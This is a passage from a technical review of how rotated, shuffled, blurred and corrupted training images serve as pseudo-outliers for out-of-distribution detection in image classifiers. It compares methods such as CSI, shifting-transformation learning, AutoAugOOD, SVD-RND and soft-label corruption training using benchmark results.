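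This result helps show which of the two rules the network learned, "Is it upright?" or "Is it familiar and upright?". All the test images in that experiment were upright, so the network's AUROC would not have improved if it had learned only to check whether an image was upright.

### Outliers to avoid, or a reason to learn shape?

These gains have two common explanations. Tack and colleagues favour the idea that rotated images occupy a region of outliers. Separating them from upright images gives the network a tighter boundary around the training distribution, and many novel images fall outside it. The other explanation, which goes back to Golan and El-Yaniv, is that telling the copies apart forces the network to learn how the parts of an object fit together. A novel object has different parts in a different arrangement, so it gets a low score whether or not it resembles a rotated training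 image.

The ranking of the alterations fits both explanations. Of the six, rotation and shuffling have the highest OOD-ness, meaning that a network trained without them already separates the altered images from the originals best. Tack and colleagues take this as support for the outlier explanation. But rotation and shuffling also change the layout while preserving most local detail, so recognising them should require some information about shape, whereas noise and blur are visible in any small patch. The shape explanation also suggests why shuffling helps less than rotation. Unlike a quarter turn, shuffling leaves seams between patches, which a network can detect without using the object's shape.

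The rotation layer scored only 88.6% on its own, which counts against a simple version of the shape explanation. Learning to predict rotation evidently doesn't guarantee that the network learns shape, perhaps because rotation can often be predicted from cues such as a bright sky at the top. Rotation prediction became much more informative when the network was also trained to tell individual images apart. In the fully trained network, the rotation part of the score reached 93.8% by itself, slightly more than the contrastive part.

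Tack and colleagues tested whether the features had become better in general. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes from features learned without labels. Its accuracy was 90.19% with rotated copies as negatives and 90.48% without them, so the copies do not simply produce better features for every purpose. This result is still compatible with the shape explanation, because texture may be enough to identify the classes, as with the zebra's stripes.

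If negatives help because they are outliers, real outliers should help too. But when Tack and colleagues used images from outside the training set as negatives, detection got worse. They attribute this to the contrastive loss, which also trains the network to distinguish the outside images from one another, a hard task that is irrelevant to detection. That seems plausible, and if so, we can't conclude much from this result about outliers under other losses.

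The most informative experiment uses mirror images, because a mirrored dog is still a normal dog and doesn't show where outliers lie. It comes from Sohn and colleagues, who developed a method much like CSI at about the same time. Their contrastive training treats altered copies as separate images. Plain contrastive training gave 89.0% on one-class CIFAR-10. Treating mirror images as different raised this to 90.7%, treating rotated copies as different raised it to 92.5%, and doing both gave 93.7%.

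The outlier explanation therefore can't be complete. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, though, because the plain version used mirroring to make its views, and some of the gain may come from no longer teaching the network to ignore mirroring. Rotation also helps about twice as much as mirroring. Either explanation could account for this, since rotated dogs are more abnormal than mirrored ones and detecting rotation probably takes more knowledge of layout.

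Sohn and colleagues propose a third explanation. The contrastive loss pushes all training images apart, and with large batches it tends to spread their vectors evenly in every direction, so a novel image always lands near some training image. In their experiments, detection was only slightly better than chance when the vectors at the network's final layer were spread almost evenly. Altered copies take up part of the space and confine the originals to the rest, which leaves more room for novel images to land away from the originals. On this account, the copies don't need to be outliers, as long as the network can tell them from the originals.

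### Treating the copies as outliers outright

Later methods use the copies in ways that test these explanations further. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* applies the uniform target of outlier exposure to a network trained without labels. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, assign every image to 4,096 nameless categories. The student learns to give one crop of an image the same assignment that the teacher gives another crop, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. For negatives, the student's target is uniform. The score compares a test image's features with those of the training images, and the method never rotates test images. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with different negatives:

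| Negatives | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Average over eight test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| Rotated CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| Rotated ImageNet | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Tiny Images subset | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Rotated Tiny Images subset | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| ImageNet, shuffled in 16 pieces | 88.3% | 89.6% |

Here the rotated training images serve as effective outliers. They did best on CIFAR-100, slightly ahead of a large collection of real outliers. This is expected if the outlier explanation is right, because rotated CIFAR-10 images lie close to the boundary that matters for near-OOD detection. The real outliers did better on average because the other test sets are more varied.

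Rotating the ImageNet images also helped, even though they came from outside the training set. This is probably because ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. Using an upright ImageNet dog as a negative teaches the network to reject dogs, which conflicts with accepting the dogs in CIFAR-10. Turning the image on its side reduces that conflict.

The experiments also suggest that the explanation about space is incomplete. With every kind of negative, the CIFAR-10 test images occupied fewer of the 4,096 categories, so their features had become more compact. Yet the shuffled ImageNet images lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100, so compact features are not enough, and the choice of negatives also matters. The poor result for shuffling does not contradict CSI's good one, because CSI shuffled its own training images and used a different loss.

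*Open-Set Recognition via Augmentation-Based Similarity Learning* (Esmaeilpour, Shu and Liu, 2022) goes further and gives the rotated copies their own classes. Open-set recognition means classifying images of known classes while rejecting images of unknown ones. The method starts with an ordinary classifier for the known classes, then adds extra outputs for "pseudo-unseen" classes. It trains the network on pairs of images to give similar outputs when the two labels match and different outputs when they don't. A rotated duck gets a different label from an upright duck. The outlier score is the total probability on the extra outputs.

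The number of spare outputs made almost no difference. With six known CIFAR-10 classes, AUROC was 83% with either 4 or 194 spare outputs. The method averaged 88.0% over five benchmarks, against 87.0% for the best alternative. It did especially well with vehicles as the known classes and animals as the unknown ones, where its AUROC was about 96%, about four points above that alternative.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues also plotted the features of known, rotated and unseen CIFAR-10 images. In most cases the unseen classes mixed with the rotated copies in one large cluster, separate from the known class. Copies altered with noise, blur or colour changes did not produce this pattern. This is the most direct evidence that rotated images can stand in for novel ones, but the plots reduce many dimensions to two, which can distort distances. The overlap also doesn't prove that an unseen animal resembles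 a rotated truck, because the network had only its spare outputs for anything that didn't fit a known class.

The method did worst relative to its rivals on house numbers, where some digits were known and the rest unseen, scoring 89.0% against 94.2% for the best alternative. Esmaeilpour and colleagues suspect that the rotations caused this. A 0 or an 8 looks much the same after a half turn, so the training pushes away copies that are indistinguishable from the originals. The problem is worse for a 6, because a half turn makes it a 9.

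## Which transformations suit which training set, and can they be chosen without real outliers?

Rotation suits photographs of dogs better than digits, and a developer who has only the training images needs to find this out before training a detector. Tack and colleagues proposed a measure called OOD-ness for this.

### How strange does the altered copy look?

The OOD-ness of rotation is the AUROC with which a contrastive network's basic outlier score separates rotated images from ordinary ones. The network is first trained on the training images without any rotated copies. An OOD-ness of 50% means that the score separates the two no better than chance.

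One network can test any number of transformations this way. A direct comparison would need a separate training run for each transformation and a set of real outliers. These are the results for one-class CIFAR-10, next to the gain in AUROC when CSI treats the altered copies as different images:

| Transformation | OOD-ness | Gain in AUROC, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 6.4 |
| Shuffled patches | 83.8% | 2.8 |
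| Cutout | 79.5% | 0.6 |
| Blur | 76.0% | 1.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 1.4 |
| Sobel filter | 69.2% | 0.4 |

OOD-ness correctly identifies the best two transformations and the worst one, but it ranks the three in between less reliably. Cutout comes third in OOD-ness, yet it helped less than blur or noise. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.77 (1 would mean the same order), but six transformations are too few to rule out chance. OOD-ness also predicts the size of the gain poorly, since rotation helped more than twice as much as shuffling even though their OOD-ness differs by only 1.4 points.

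One likely reason is that a blanked-out square is conspicuous, but a network can spot it without learning anything about shape.

OOD-ness also measures only whether pseudo-outliers lie outside the training distribution. Tack and colleagues want them to be "nearby" as well, and still meaningful as pictures. A plain grey rectangle would probably have an OOD-ness close to 100% but teach the network almost nothing about the boundary. The developer still has to use judgement to exclude such cases.

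Adding noise, blur or shuffling to rotation raised the AUROC only slightly, from 94.31% to between 94.60% and 94.66%. Tack and colleagues kept rotation alone because it is simpler.

### Textures have no right way up

OOD-ness succeeds most clearly on textures, where rotation fails. Tack and colleagues trained CSI on the Describable Textures Dataset, a collection of close-up photographs of patterns, and used pictures of fabrics as the outliers. A woven or speckled surface looks much the same after a quarter turn, and rotation had an OOD-ness of 50.6%, almost exactly chance, compared with 75.7% for Gaussian noise.

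The detection results were consistent with this. Contrastive training without altered copies reached an AUROC of 70.3%. Treating rotated copies as different from the originals lowered it to 65.9%, while treating noisy copies as different raised it to 80.1%. Rotation probably hurt detection because the loss trains the network to separate pictures that do not differ meaningfully, which pushes it towards irrelevant details.

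Many practical image collections have this property, and Tack and colleagues give steel surfaces, fabrics and aerial photographs as examples. One reviewer of their paper doubted that rotation would be enough for real datasets, and another asked for a principled way to choose the transformations. OOD-ness partly meets that request, but the published evidence for it covers only six transformations on CIFAR-10 and two on textures.

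### Shifting-transformation learning keeps the class labels

In *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021) try to automate the choice of transformations. They also use the transformed copies differently from the methods described so far.

The network has one shared encoder, which turns an image into features, and a set of small output networks called heads. The main head classifies ordinary images, and each transformation adds its own two-layer heads. The seven candidate transformations are rotation, translation, noise, blur, cutout, sharpening and colour distortion. Each has several settings, such as four angles for rotation and four strengths, including zero, for noise.

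For each transformation, one head learns to recognise the setting. With N transformations, the self-supervised loss is:

L_self = (1/N) × Σ λ_n × [sum over altered copies of −log p_n(setting)]

Here Σ runs over the transformations, p_n(setting) is the probability that head n assigns to the setting actually used, and λ_n is the weight of that task. The loss is "self-supervised" because the program that alters the image also supplies the label.

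If the training images have class labels, each transformation gets another head, which learns to name the original class from the altered copy:

L_sup = (1/N) × Σ λ′_n × [sum over altered copies of −log p′_n(class)]

The total loss is L_main + L_self + L_sup, where L_main is the usual cross-entropy on ordinary images.

For the dog turned on its side, the setting head should predict "90 degrees" and the class head should predict "dog". If the class head gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, its loss is 0.11, and more training would push the probability higher. Outlier exposure would penalize the same prediction and push the probability down towards 0.10.

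The altered copies serve as extra tasks, and training never treats them as outliers, so strictly speaking they are not pseudo-outliers. This also makes a bad choice of transformation less harmful, because a mirrored dog that keeps the label "dog" does not make the classifier less confident about real dogs.

In the labelled version, the method combines the class probabilities from the main head with those from the class heads, which receive altered versions of the test image, and weights them by λ. The closer the combined probabilities are to uniform, the more likely the image is to be an outlier. The heads should classify a familiar dog as "dog" whether the image is rotated or sharpened. For an outlier such as a teapot, one head might favour "truck" and another "ship", so averaging their probabilities leaves no class with a high probability. The method can also use the main head alone, which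 is faster.

### Choosing by how well the network classifies

Mohseni and colleagues first tested single transformations and pairs, using only the self-supervised heads and equal weights. Rotation was the most effective transformation for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet-30, a set of thirty ImageNet classes. For CIFAR-100 it was among the least effective, while sharpening and colour distortion were among the best. Other methods that rely on rotation had trouble with CIFAR-100 too. With CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier reached an AUROC of 78.26%, compared with 74.73% for the earlier network that also predicts rotations. CSI reached 75.98% from the upright image and 78.44% when it averaged over four angles.

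The plates, oranges and other things in CIFAR-100 that look similar at any angle can't be the whole explanation, because CSI with rotation did very well on the same pictures, grouped into broad classes, in Tack and colleagues' one-class tests. The best transformation therefore seems to depend on the task and the training method as well as on the images.

The selection procedure has two stages. The first chooses which transformations to use. Seven candidates give 2^7 = 128 possible sets, and training a network on each would be slow, so the procedure uses Bayesian optimisation:

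1. Pick a set of transformations and give each of them a weight of 1.
2. Train the network on them for 50 epochs.
3. Measure L_main, the ordinary classification loss, on held-out ID images.
4. Use all the results so far to pick a promising next set, and repeat.

The procedure favors the transformations that best help the network classify new images of the known classes, and it uses no outliers at any step.

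The second stage adjusts the weights by gradient descent. This is less obvious than it sounds, because L_main does not contain the weights λ. They affect it only through training. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, α for the learning rate and g_n for the gradient of task n's loss, including the factor 1/N. One training step gives:

θ′ = θ − α × (g_main + λ_1 g_1 + λ_2 g_2 + …)

If V is the classification loss on the held-out images, the chain rule gives:

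dV/dλ_n = −α × (g_n · ∇V(θ′))

The dot product is positive when a step that improves task n also improves classification of the held-out images. In that case a larger λ_n lowers V, so the procedure raises the weight. Suppose the network had only two parameters and ∇V was (2, 1). A task with gradient (1, 0.5) would have a dot product of 2.5, so its weight would rise. A task with gradient (−1, 1) would have a dot product of −1, so its weight would fall.

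The procedure arrived at these sets and self-supervised weights:

| Training set | Chosen transformations and weights |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | colour distortion 3.28, rotation 2.75, sharpening 2.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | blur 4.31, sharpening 3.96, translation 2.96, colour distortion 2.26 |
| ImageNet-30 | noise 5.38, sharpening 4.76, rotation 3.38 |

It left rotation out for CIFAR-100, as the tests with real outliers would have suggested. But for CIFAR-10 it gave the highest weight to colour distortion, which had done relatively poorly in those tests. Colour distortion may work better in a set of three than alone or in a pair, or it may help classification more than detection.

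### Is classification a good enough guide?

Mohseni and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Using all seven transformations with equal weights gave an AUROC of 90.36%. Learning only the weights gave 91.72%, choosing only the set gave 92.90%, and doing both gave 93.12%. Choosing the set therefore accounts for nearly all of the benefit. They suggest that the gradient method is guided by the effect of only a few updates, whereas the search uses the result of a longer training run.

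They then changed the objective of both stages from minimising the classification loss to making the network's output uniform on a sample of real outliers from Tiny Images. AUROC rose by only 0.12 points, to 93.24%. That gain is about as large as the variation between repeated runs in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, so real outliers made almost no difference to the choice of transformations.

That is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of datasets, and CSI without labels is a counterexample. Rotated copies slightly lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier there, so a search guided by that accuracy would have rejected rotation. The two goals may agree better in Mohseni and colleagues' method because the copies keep their labels and so help classification directly. Their method improved accuracy, for example by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

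### Large average gains from a few test sets

The full method improved the average AUROC over six outlier sets for each training set:

| Training set | Ordinary classifier | CSI, averaged over four angles | Setting heads only | Setting and class heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.98% | 94.37% | 95.42% | 95.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.84% | 79.98% | 80.78% | 84.35% |
| ImageNet-30 | 87.01% | 95.67% | 92.08% | 96.69% |

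Keeping the class labels on altered copies made little difference on CIFAR-10 but added 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.6 on ImageNet-30. Without these labels, the method was worse than CSI on ImageNet-30.

Part of the gain comes from combining several heads at test time. Using only its main head, the trained network scored 93.83% on CIFAR-10, 79.30% on CIFAR-100 and 92.59% on ImageNet-30. On CIFAR-100, about two thirds of the improvement over an ordinary classifier came from this combined scoring, and a third from better features in the main classifier.

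Mohseni and colleagues also compared their method with RandAugment and AutoAugment, two standard recipes for altering training images while keeping the labels, which need no extra heads. These raised the CIFAR-10 average to 92.72% and 92.46%, more than half of the full method's gain. On CIFAR-100, their gain was only about a quarter of the full method's. The seven shifting transformations could not be used in the same way because they changed the images so much that training did not converge.

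The averages hide large differences between test sets. On CIFAR-100, the full method beat the ordinary classifier by 16.6 points on Places365, 13.3 on CIFAR-10 and 11.5 on house numbers, but by only 2.7 on textures, 0.7 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.3 on LSUN. The gap between Places365 and LSUN is odd because both consist of photographs of scenes. A method that had learned to detect unfamiliar images in general should have made similar gains on both.

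Adding the class heads also made some results worse. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, AUROC on textures fell from 85.47% to 77.99%. With CIFAR-10, AUROC on house numbers fell from 99.92% to 96.60%.

On ImageNet-30, the full method's lead over CSI depends on one test set, photographs of food, where it scored 96.49% against 89.04% for CSI. On the other five sets, CSI was ahead by about 0.3 points on average. The manuscript is labelled "Work in progress", and these patterns would need explaining before anyone could rely on the averages.

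With CIFAR-10 as the training set, outlier exposure, which trains on real outliers, had a slightly higher average than shifting-transformation learning, at 96.24%, and did better on house numbers, at 98.76%. Shifting-transformation learning was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, with 94.07% against 93.41%.

### The same training images can need different transformations

A more basic objection is that the best transformation depends on the outliers, which nobody has seen yet. *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) tested this on 420 tasks. A hyperparameter is a setting the developer chooses before training.

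The researchers used three kinds of detector. One learns to restore an altered image, one learns to push altered copies away from a central point, and one learns to recognise the alteration, as Golan and El-Yaniv's network does. In 360 of the tasks, one class was familiar and another was novel. In the other 60, the researchers made the anomalies by blanking out a patch, turning the image upside down or inverting its colours. This let them control how closely the training alteration matched the anomaly.

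These are the average AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for the detector that recognises alterations:

| Alteration used in training | Blanked patch | Upside down | Inverted colours | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanked patch (cutout) | 79.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Turned upside down | 63.9% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Inverted colours | 64.5% | 71.7% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
| Rotation, flip and shift combined | 76.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% |

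For each artificial anomaly, the matching alteration worked best with all three detectors. Cutout helped detect only missing patches.

Yoo and colleagues concede that this may seem obvious, but it limits every method that looks only at ID images. The training images are identical in every column of the table, so choosing by OOD-ness or classification loss would give the same transformation whether the future anomalies were missing patches or upside-down images. Because the best choice differs between these cases, no such rule can be right in both. One way round the problem is the combined alteration, which was never the best choice for an artificial anomaly but came fairly close each time, and did best on novel classes. For the detector that restores images, however, it did worse on novel classes than a simple flip.

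The strength of an alteration matters too. When the anomalies had blanked patches averaging about a fifth of the image's width, training with small patches improved the detector that restores images. Training with patches at least 60% as wide as the image made it worse than training without altered copies.

The wrong type of alteration did similar harm. Nine of the thirteen alterations that Yoo and colleagues tried made this detector significantly worse at detecting missing patches, and only the three that change a small region made it better.

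For detecting novel classes, rotating images and turning them upside down worked best across four datasets. That supports the usual choice for object photographs, but the average can hide losses on some classes. In one experiment, airplanes were the familiar class and rotated airplanes were the pseudo-outliers. Detection improved on average, especially for birds, frogs and deer, but got worse for cars and trucks, which had been easy to detect. Yoo and colleagues explain this by the backgrounds. Cars and trucks usually stand on the ground, so a detector can already separate them from airplanes. Rotated airplanes still have sky around them, so training on them makes the detector focus on other things with sky behind them, such as birds.

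Their experiment with house numbers shows how much the usefulness of a transformation depends on the outliers the detector will face. With 6 as the familiar digit and 9 as the novel one, training on rotated copies raised the AUROC from 54.9% to 90.3%, because a rotated 6 looks almost the same as a 9. If 9 were also a known class, the same copies would teach the detector to reject 9s when it should accept them.

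### Who chose the transformation, and what had they seen?

Yoo and colleagues accuse much of the field of using test results to choose transformations, a practice their paper's subtitle calls "Creating the Illusion of Success". A developer can try several transformations, check which one detects the test anomalies best and report that result. The method then appears to need no outliers, although labelled outliers guided its most important setting.

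Some studies chose different outliers for different datasets. Ding, Pang and Shen used CutMix for most datasets but switched to real outliers from another medical dataset for three medical ones. Work on outlier exposure used Tiny Images for tests on CIFAR-10 and a larger version of ImageNet for tests on ImageNet. These choices may be sensible, but a fair comparison would have to let the competing methods be adjusted for each dataset too.

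A similar problem exists outside image detection, in anomaly detection for graphs (networks of linked items). Li, Wang and van Leeuwen report in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* that most methods choose their settings either arbitrarily or with help from the labels.

The accusation applies less directly to Tack and colleagues and to Mohseni and colleagues, whose selection rules use only ID images. But people who already knew the standard benchmarks drew up the lists of candidate transformations. Most of those benchmarks also test the same kind of novelty, an unfamiliar class of object, so a selection rule can look more general than it is. Defects in factory products are a better test because a defect, such as a scratch on a bottle, doesn't change the object's class.

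### Automatic choice across very different images

*Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2024) includes such defects among its ten datasets, along with brain scans, skin lesions, aircraft and handwritten digits. Its selection method, AutoAugOOD, is similar to OOD-ness but mixes several transformations instead of choosing one.

A pre-trained network turns the training images and their altered copies into features. The method reduces each set of features to one dimension and calculates the divergence between them, which is larger when the altered copies differ more from the originals. A softmax turns the divergences into probabilities. During training, the method draws a random number of transformations according to these probabilities and applies them one after another to make each batch of negatives.

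The largest improvements over CSI came on images where rotation is a poor choice. With both methods trained from scratch, AUROC rose from 65.6% to 95.3% on MVTecAD's photographs of industrial products and from 60.9% to 89.6% on head scans. On one-class CIFAR-10 it rose only from 94.3% to 95.4%. AUROC averaged 92.5% over all ten datasets, compared with 82.3% for CSI, and the standard deviation across datasets fell from 14.2 to 5.8 points.

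The two methods differ in other ways, so a more direct test is to replace AutoAugOOD with a fixed transformation and leave everything else the same:

| Negatives | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Industrial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 91.4% | 59.4% |
| Rotation | 98.5% | 87.9% | 64.3% |
| Cutout | 87.9% | 78.4% | 68.2% |
| CutPaste | 98.6% | 83.9% | 95.0% |
| AutoAugOOD | 99.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% |

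CutPaste copies a patch of an image to another place in the same image, producing something like a small defect. It did almost as well as AutoAugOOD on industrial products and digits but poorly on CIFAR-10. The paper prints an average of 83.6% for CutPaste, but the three figures in its row average 92.5%. Automatic selection therefore beats the best fixed choice by about 5 points on average, not by the 11 or more points calculated from the printed averages.

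Rotation lowered the CIFAR-10 result here, although it was the best transformation for CSI on the same images. This may be because the two methods use different losses. CSI trains the network to tell ordinary photographs apart from one another as well as from their rotated copies. In this method, the negatives are all altered images, so the loss does less to train the network to tell one dog from another. A ranking of transformations for one training method may not hold for another.

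The same paper's theory shows why pseudo-outliers should also be close to the training data. Suppose that ordinary images, real outliers and pseudo-outliers each form a bell-shaped cluster with a standard deviation of 1 along the same line. The detector places its boundary halfway between the ordinary images and the pseudo-outliers. If the real outliers and the pseudo-outliers both lie 4 units from the ordinary images, the boundary is at 2, and the detector misses 2.3% of the real outliers. If the pseudo-outliers lie 8 units away instead, the boundary moves to 4, and the detector misses half of the real outliers.

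AutoAugOOD nevertheless gives the highest probability to the transformations that move images furthest. Only the list of candidate transformations prevents the images from being moved too far, so a person still makes that part of the choice, as with OOD-ness. The method uses no labelled outliers, but it also depends on a pre-trained network, which brings in knowledge from outside the training set.

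### Unlabelled data from the real task

Yoo and colleagues propose using unlabelled test data, which contain both familiar images and the anomalies to be found, to choose a transformation. If the altered copies resemble the anomalies, the training images and altered copies together should lie close to the test data in the network's feature space. A developer can measure this distance for each transformation without knowing which test images are anomalous.

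*DSV* (Yoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a score for trained detectors. The score estimates how well the altered copies match the unknown anomalies, and on 21 tasks it selected better detectors than a wide range of other selection methods. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) tunes the alteration during training, again using unlabelled data that include anomalies. *TSA on AutoPilot* (Deforce, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to time series, choosing both the type of alteration and its strength.

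These methods avoid the limit on rules that use only ID images, because the unlabelled data differ when the anomalies differ. But they still use real outliers, although unlabelled ones. A factory can collect unlabelled photographs from its production line and expect some to show defects. If only one photograph in a thousand does, the unlabelled set looks almost the same as the training set and gives little information about which alteration to choose.

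## When does a corrupted image become an outlier?

The strength of a corruption matters as much as its type. A useful corrupted outlier should be more degraded than a slightly noisy photo of a dog, which the classifier should still label as a dog, but not so degraded that it no longer resembles a photograph.

### Blur, and a detector that preferred it

One early attempt, *Novelty Detection Via Blurring* (Choi and Chung, 2019), started from a failure of random network distillation, a detector that needs no class labels. The detector uses two networks. One, g, has fixed random weights, and the other, f, is trained to reproduce g's output on the training images. The outlier score of a new image x is the squared distance ‖f(x) − g(x)‖², which should be large for unfamiliar images because f was not trained on such images.

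When trained on CIFAR-10, the detector usually gave house numbers lower outlier scores than real CIFAR-10 test images, with an AUROC of 21.1% and a TNR of 0.8% at 95% TPR. It made the same mistake on blurred CIFAR-10 images, as blurring lowered the average score from 5.63 to 5.19 (in units of 10⁻⁵). Adding noise raised the average, to 6.44 at the highest level tested. Since the detector already handled noise correctly, blur was the more promising corruption to train against.

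Choi and Chung blurred images with the singular value decomposition. Each colour channel of a CIFAR image is a 32-by-32 table of numbers, which the decomposition writes as a sum of up to 32 simple layers:

channel = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The weights σ run from largest to smallest. Dropping the last K layers removes fine detail and leaves the broad pattern, and with K = 28 only four layers remain. The new detector, SVD-RND, adds a second random network, g₁, for the blurred copies. The network f must reproduce g₀ on sharp images and g₁ on blurred ones, so it must learn to tell them apart. The outlier score is ‖f(x) − g₀(x)‖².

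These are the TNRs at 95% TPR for CIFAR-10, with other alterations in the same framework for comparison:

| Copies used in training | House numbers | LSUN scenes | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| Rotated | 23.5% | 24.6% | 30.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 47.4% | 80.3% | 73.8% |
| Singular-value blur | 96.9% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

Choi and Chung say the blurred copies help because networks otherwise mistake images with little fine detail for in-distribution ones. House numbers are mostly smooth shapes on smooth backgrounds, so a blurred CIFAR-10 image resembles them in its lack of detail, whatever its subject. The experiments didn't include the harder test of distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

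Modest evidence suggests that the network also learned about content. A linear classifier trained on features from its fifteenth layer classified CIFAR-10 images with 55.6% accuracy, compared with 42.1% for the version without blur. But when Choi and Chung used a deeper classifier, features from a network with random weights did just as well.

Whether the method worked depended on the strength of the blur. Dropping only 5, 10 or 15 layers failed because the network could not distinguish the copies from the originals. Choi and Chung tried dropping between 18 and 28 layers and chose the best number using 1,000 images from the test outlier sets, which a developer would not have.

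They also propose a rule that needs no outliers. For each image, they divide the σ values by their sum and calculate the entropy of the result, which is high when many layers matter. They then make several blurred sets whose average entropies are evenly spaced, starting at half the original value. With four sets, the targets are 50%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% of the original. Four blurred sets gave TNRs of 94.1%, 95.4% and 95.9% on the three test sets, about as good as the tuned version. With three blurred sets, the last two TNRs fell to 82.7% and 83.6%. Using a range of blur strengths therefore largely removed the need to search for the right one, though the number of sets still mattered.

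### Neither a dog nor an outlier

SVD-RND treats every blurred copy as an outlier, which is riskier for a classifier because it still has to classify images correctly. Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021), in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, measured the harm on CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, a common image network. They used fifteen types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog, elastic warping and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

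One network was trained only on clean images, and a second on corrupted images that kept their class labels. A third was trained with outlier exposure on equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, with all the corrupted images treated as outliers. The second and third networks were better at detection than the first, but worse at classification. With outlier exposure, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.6%.

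Both losses are informative. If every corrupted image still showed its object, keeping the labels should have done little harm. If none did, calling them outliers shouldn't have cost accuracy. Techapanurak and colleagues conclude that the 75 combinations of type and severity cover the whole range between ID and OOD, and that each needs its own label. Their method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean images.
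2. Apply one of the 75 corruptions to every training image and record the share that this classifier still gets right, acc. Repeat for the other 74.
3. Give the true class a probability of acc in the label, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Train a new network from scratch. Leave each image clean with probability 0.8. Otherwise, draw a random number between 1/K and 1, and apply the corruption whose acc is closest to it.
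5. Use the entropy of the new network's class probabilities, −Σ p(k) log p(k), as the outlier score.

The random draw in step 4 spreads the labels evenly between certainty and ignorance, even if many of the corruptions do about the same damage. Techapanurak and colleagues chose the value 0.8 based on classification accuracy on held-out ID images, so the method needs no outliers at any stage.

Suppose the clean-trained classifier gets 40% of CIFAR-100 images right after a certain blur. The label gives the true class 0.40 and each of the other 99 classes 0.60/99, or about 0.006. The same numbers come from mixing the two labels that outlier exposure uses, with a weight of 0.394 on the ordinary label and 0.606 on the uniform one. In general, the weight on the ordinary label is:

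(acc − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

At an accuracy of 1%, which is chance for a hundred classes, this weight is zero and the label is uniform. The label has the same form as the ideal output under outlier exposure, except that the weight replaces the probability that the image came from the training data. The blurred image's label has an entropy of 3.43, about three quarters of the maximum of 4.61, so a network that learned this label perfectly would give the image a fairly high outlier score.

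### Is accuracy a good measure of damage?

A single label per corruption is crude. A black dog on snow stays recognizable under a blur that would hide a brown dog in mud, but both get the same label. The accuracy also depends on the classifier used to measure it. A network that has seen only clean images can fail on noise that a person would barely notice, and the label then reflects the network's weakness rather than damage to the image.

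Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, compared several ways of turning severity into a label, including the accuracy of people in vision experiments, the accuracy of a network, and measures of image similarity. For rotation, the resulting curves differed widely. They also tried a simple formula from earlier work, in which the probability of the true class is:

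1 − φ²(1 − 1/K)

φ is the severity, from 0 to 1. With ten classes and half the image covered, the true class gets 0.775, a much milder reduction than many classifiers' accuracy would suggest.

The label can also change as the network learns. In *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) corrupt held-out images at each severity and compare the network's average confidence with its accuracy. They then adjust the true class's probability in the training label for that severity in proportion to the calibration error, lowering it if the network is overconfident and raising it if the network is underconfident. Noise that causes mistakes only early in training should therefore end up with a higher true-class probability than severe noise that hides the object.

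The remaining probability could also go mainly to similar classes, as in Wan and colleagues' soft labels. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) suggests that the label for a mostly hidden truck could give more of this probability to other vehicles than to unrelated classes.

 

These alternatives come from work on accuracy and calibration that didn't measure OOD detection. Siedel and colleagues found that soft labels helped with single transformations, but the gain disappeared as they added more types. With a standard mix of fourteen, labels based on a network's accuracy gave 79.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.2% for ordinary labels. This could limit the use of soft labels for detection, where Techapanurak and colleagues got their best result from the full set of fifteen corruptions.

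### A large average with one bad failure

The soft labels removed the loss in accuracy. The CIFAR-100 network classified 79.21% of clean test images correctly, against 79.28% after ordinary training. Its average TNR at 95% TPR over eight outlier sets rose from 25.19% to 86.04%. Outlier exposure with real outliers from Tiny Images reached only 42.82%. However, it was slightly ahead when the training set was CIFAR-10, with 95.28% against 92.05%.

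The gain depended heavily on which corruptions the network saw:

| Corruptions used in training | Average TNR |
|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 25.87% |
| Gaussian noise | 37.20% |
| JPEG compression | 62.98% |
| Elastic warping | 77.88% |
| Elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG | 58.44% |
| Zoom blur, snow and frost | 76.84% |
| All fifteen | 86.04% |

Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, was the worst single type and barely improved on ordinary training. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' failure with noisy copies. Elastic warping, which bends outlines but leaves most colours and textures alone, was the best. JPEG compression came second without bending outlines, so warping may not work by teaching shape, as rotation seems to.

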